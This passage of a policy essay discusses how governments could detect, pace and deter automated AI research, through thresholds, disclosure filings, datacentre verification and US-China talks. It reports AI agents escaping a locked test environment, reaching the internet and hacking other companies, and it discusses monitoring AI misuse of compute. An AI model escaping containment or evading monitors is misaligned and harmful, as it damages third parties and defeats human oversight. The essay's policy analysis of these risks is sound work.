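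That sequence makes sense, and an early announcement would give laboratories more time to learn about the threshold. But Anthropic may already have crossed a threshold of "substantial" automation, since AI collaborates on more than 90% of its research and development. If it has, and France announced this threshold now, each month without a response would suggest that France was bluffing. The author thinks France is unlikely to act before AI substantially automates research, so other governments could reasonably discount the warning until then.

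The announcement might still be useful as publicity, because it could start a debate about cooperation even if nobody expected a missile strike. The author intends this, but isn't sure it would do more good than harm. A threat first made to get attention may also be harder to believe when a government needs it to deter.

Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, also take nuclear deterrence as their model, but they want Europe to set clear thresholds for coercion or disruption. Such thresholds are easier to set for actions aimed at Europe. If a foreign government cut European hospitals off from the AI services they relied on, Europe would know the same day and would not need spies inside a laboratory to show that someone had crossed the line.

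## What can states do before they agree on a threshold?

A government that doubts any threshold it could set today can wait to set one and use the time to learn how to detect a recursion, check what its rivals are doing and respond quickly. On 28 July 2026, employees of several leading AI companies asked the US government for something close to this in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day, some of them from senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

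Frontier lab employees signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). They feared that automated research could speed up AI beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and they thought competition made it very hard for any company or country to slow down alone. They did not ask any company to slow down yet.

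Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts the two months before the letter. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies. OpenAI endorsed the letter, writing that AI might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, but it gave no figure for that acceleration.

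The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* points out that companies and countries would have to slow down together, and that each would want proof that the others were complying. Many of the letter's requests are therefore for ways to check on other people's research.

### What the Institute for Progress recommends

Nine days after the letter, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published a plan for what the government could do. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) divides the letter's argument into three claims and assesses each one.

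The first claim is that AI companies are close to fully automating their research. Fist and colleagues found some evidence for this, including the growing length of software tasks that AI can complete and statements by OpenAI and Anthropic leaders that point to full automation by 2028. A simple METR model projected that more than 99% of AI research tasks would be automated in 2032. However, Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent speed-up as of August. METR's November assessment weakened that objection, at least for Anthropic.

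They considered the second claim, that automation would pose serious risks, plausible but hard to evaluate. New means of attack might arrive faster than defences, developers might lose control of their systems, and one company might gain great power from internal models far ahead of those available to the public.

The third claim, that building the option to pace AI is a good response, depends on what "pacing" means. Fist and colleagues propose a conditional version. Analysts would work out which kinds of automated research are most dangerous and set thresholds for them. If a company exceeded one, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips into safety research, defences against AI-driven harm, or wider use of existing AI. AI progress could still be much faster than today. A breach would only "trigger consideration" of such a shift, and nobody has to commit to anything now.

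The plan has 23 recommendations, chosen because they would be worth carrying out even if the risks turn out to be small. Several, such as those on electricity supply and defences against biological threats, have little to do with thresholds. The following recommendations would speed up detection or make an agreement easier to reach.

| Recommendations | What would change |
|---|---|
| 1–2: disclosure | Companies publish how often people review AI's work and how far unreleased models are ahead of public ones. Congress requires reports of serious incidents and protects whistleblowers. |
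| 3: expertise in government | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI for the US government, gets at least $84 million a year and places staff inside AI companies. |
| 5, 12 and 18: intelligence | Agencies watch Chinese laboratories more closely, look for undeclared datacentres and keep a register of where American chips go. |
| 6: guidelines | CAISI drafts thresholds and if-then commitments before anyone needs them. |
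| 7–11: verification | Government and industry build and test ways to check how a datacentre is using its chips. |
| 22–23: diplomacy | The United States works on shared guidelines and verification with China and with other countries that have AI institutes. |

The disclosure measures would fill a gap in state law. According to the Institute for Progress, neither California's SB 53 nor New York's similar law would have required OpenAI to report that its agents had escaped and attacked other companies.

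Verification is the least developed part. Inspectors could meter a datacentre's power use and infer what kind of work the chips are doing. Security features inside the chips could confirm how their owner uses them. An outside party could rerun a small sample of the work to check that it matches what the owner declared. A trusted AI inspector could read the confidential data, report only whether the owner had kept the agreement, and wipe its memory. None of these methods is mature, and by one optimistic count barely 50 people in the world work on them. Without them, governments that wanted a reliable agreement today would probably have to inspect datacentres on a large scale or shut them down.

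These methods also differ in how well they could detect automated research. A power meter may reveal a large training run, but it probably couldn't distinguish automated research from ordinary software work. Of the four methods, only the AI inspector could plausibly determine whether people still choose the research problems, but both governments would have to trust the same inspector.

Some of the other recommendations would make it harder for China to see what American companies are doing. The Institute for Progress wants intelligence agencies to help those companies "track and mislead industrial espionage campaigns" and protect their models from theft by states. It also wants tighter chip controls and other measures, which it thinks might extend the American lead from about eight months to more than two years. These steps make sense for a country trying to protect its technology and gain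 time to manage the risks, but under MAIM each state relies on spying to learn whether its rival has crossed the line. If the Chinese government could see less of American research while falling further behind, it would have more reason to act on a guess.

### A filing every quarter

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would require some AI developers to report confidentially to the US federal government every quarter on how far they had automated their research. If automation changed materially between filings, a developer would have to report the change within four business days of discovering it. The plan covers developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI adapted the schedule from the reports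 that listed companies file with the US securities regulator.

The main figures would be ones an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work. A company's own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' work its AI does, would only supplement them. These estimates would include Anthropic's figure of 26%, which came from its own models' ratings.

Companies would also report how much of the AI's output a person examined. The government would test whether reviewers have enough time and knowledge to assess that volume of work, and whether they can and do step in before others build on it. These checks would expose a laboratory that pays one employee to approve plans without reading them. They would also give "fully autonomous" a more usable meaning than a yes-or-no definition does.

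Regular filings would help with the reaction lag, though less as research speeds up. If companies filed at the end of each quarter without delay, the government's latest figures would be a month and a half old on average. In that time, a company would make 3 months of ordinary progress if research ran at twice the ordinary pace, and 15 months if it ran at ten times. A report due within four business days, or six calendar days with a weekend, would still allow two months of ordinary progress at the tenfold pace. The four days would also start only when the company noticed the change, and Anthropic has told investors that it recognised an acceleration only after it had happened.

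ARI's proposal links disclosure to action more firmly than the Institute for Progress's does. Each company would have to specify in advance when it would stop developing or using a model. Senior officials could also order an immediate halt, which would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

These powers reach only companies under American jurisdiction, and the filings would be secret, so Beijing would learn little from them. The filings would still help with deterrence. Washington needs to know that American laboratories are below the threshold before it can credibly assure Beijing that they are. American analysts would also learn what automated research looks like from the inside, which would help them interpret intelligence from China.

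### Safeguards with a deadline

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) treats the arrival of strong AI research ability as a deadline for getting ready. The paper grew out of a two-day workshop with 20 experts, and its co-authors work at institutions including Redwood Research in the United States and Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab in China. In Beijing in 2024, an international group of scientists had called for a red line against AI that improves itself without explicit human approval and assistance, but nobody had settled what meaningful approval would involve.

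Clymer and colleagues recommend four safeguards. AI companies should have two of them in place before AI agents automate most of their research and engineering:

- *Understanding:* the company's staff thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its systems, in every detail that matters for safety.
- *Detection of misuse:* the company can tell if its own AI agents are seriously misusing computing power, for instance by starting a training run nobody authorised.

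The other two should be ready before AI agents can improve AI rapidly to a catastrophic level:

- *Disclosure:* the company quickly tells its home government about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from AI-accelerated research.
- *Security:* the company can stop both people and AI systems from stealing its critical software.

The test for the first deadline is whether AI has automated most of a company's research, meaning that losing its AI agents would hurt productivity more than laying off half of its researchers and software engineers. Anthropic has probably passed that point. If AI accounts for 80% of a twofold speed-up, as METR guesses, losing it would cut the company's pace from 2 times to about 1.2 times the old rate, a loss of about 40%. Under Cotra's assumption that discovery grows with the square root of labour, losing half the researchers would slow discovery by about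 30%, and overall progress by less. This comparison is rough, partly because a smaller staff could supervise fewer agents.

The second deadline would arrive when a handful of people with ordinary technical skills could use AI agents to reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with less than 100 times the computing power of a leading training run. Catastrophic capabilities are those that could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this deadline may never arrive.

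A 2025 paper calls its thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". A deadline like this can get companies and governments to prepare without arguing over punishment, but nothing happens when someone misses it. The paper also estimates that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. Work that began when the paper appeared would therefore finish in 2027 at the earliest, and the first deadline has probably passed.

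### What Trump and Xi have agreed

American and Chinese leaders have started to talk about AI, but they have not publicly discussed a threshold for automated research. Talks between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping earlier in 2026 ended with nothing signed, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). Officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. At the White House a few days later, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

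That summit produced the clearest Chinese record so far, a State Council text of 26 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes it alongside the American version. Both texts set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another session planned by or in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The main difference is that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where the State Council writes "AI". The Trump administration uses that phrase for AI in general, so it does not show that the talks concern superintelligence in Hendrycks's sense. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

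Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, but he did not define the term. They still disagreed in public, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi again calling for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

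The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the most specific account of the guardrails the next day, in a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said both leaders agreed that a human should be involved before any major military operation begins, and that AI should not take major military actions on its own. He also said competition over AI would not affect this agreement. Days earlier, the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

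Neither the September texts nor the press accounts of the November summit mention automated AI research as a red line for either government, though the leaders may have gone further in private. Xi's principle of human control could cover a recursion, which is by definition research without people, but Bessent described it as applying to military decisions. That agreement would affect how a state enforces a red line, since a person would have to approve a strike on a datacentre. A covert cyberattack might not count as a major operation, and so might not need that approval.

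The incident channel could be useful if a model escaped, or if one government mistook a software fault for sabotage. The published texts don't require either side to report how fast its research is going. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Would better information lead to action?

Better information would make a later decision much easier. Suppose again that missing a recursion is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and that a dangerous loop has a 5% chance each month of getting beyond reach. If the loop raises a state's monthly indicator by one standard deviation, and the state allows one false alarm in ten years, it needs about 9.6 months to detect the loop. The chance that the loop has escaped by then is 39%. If the jump is twice as large, the delay falls to 2.4 months and the chance of escape to 12%. The state with the weaker indicator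 should act at once if it thinks danger is more than 22% likely, while the state with the stronger one can wait until the chance of danger reaches 49%. Improving indicators therefore makes waiting more valuable, and it fits the preference for transparency over rigid thresholds that some researchers expressed to Field and colleagues.

But seeing the danger doesn't guarantee a response. The Obama White House played down its own defence officials' warnings about North Korea's missiles, and Anthropic declared its threshold met while still working out what that implied. Two quarterly filings would have covered the six months in which Claude came to lead a quarter of Anthropic's research, but neither would have specified what officials should do. If governments haven't decided in advance which level matters, they will reopen the argument with every new figure, and anyone who prefers to wait can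 ask for another quarter of data.

Delay also makes some limits harder to impose. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) warns that there is less room for restraint once developers release a capability or nuclear planners adopt it. It describes an effort to bring AI laboratories together with governments and weapons experts before that happens. The effort included a meeting in April 2026.

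A state may also refuse to let inspectors in until it faces a threat. Hendrycks and colleagues expected the danger of sabotage to push rivals into accepting inspections. If they are right, a government that waits for information from inspections before making its threat will never get it. This objection applies mainly to measures that would show who is choosing the research problems, because those require entry to a rival's laboratory or at least its computers. Satellite images, chip records and spying need nobody's consent.

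States can develop inspection and thresholds together. The Institute for Progress recommends that the American and Chinese governments use their new dialogue both to write common guidelines for automated research and to discuss which verification methods they would accept. It notes that American and Chinese companies have already signed the same safety commitments, at a 2024 summit in Seoul. It also proposes a contest for verification teams, in which each team would run a small datacentre under a mock agreement and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching another team cheating. The organisers would learn which limits inspectors can enforce.

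The Institute for Progress cites the precedent of Project Vela, the American programme for detecting nuclear explosions, which began in 1959 while governments were still negotiating a test ban. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections, and they kept negotiating over those. But other countries can detect a nuclear explosion from abroad, which may not be true of automated AI research, and four years of preparation would be far too long if the forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 are right.

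Before agreeing on a deterrence threshold, the United States and China could agree on what to count, such as the share of computing power that goes to AI agents whose work nobody reviews. They could collect the figures from their own companies and exchange national totals. Either government could lie at first, but lying would be riskier if both expected meters to be installed later. After two or three exchanges, they would have a baseline for a first threshold. Crossing it would only require them to meet within, say, two weeks and allow an inspection. A government that would never accept a threat of sabotage might accept these terms, which would also give the officials who read the figures a deadline for responding.
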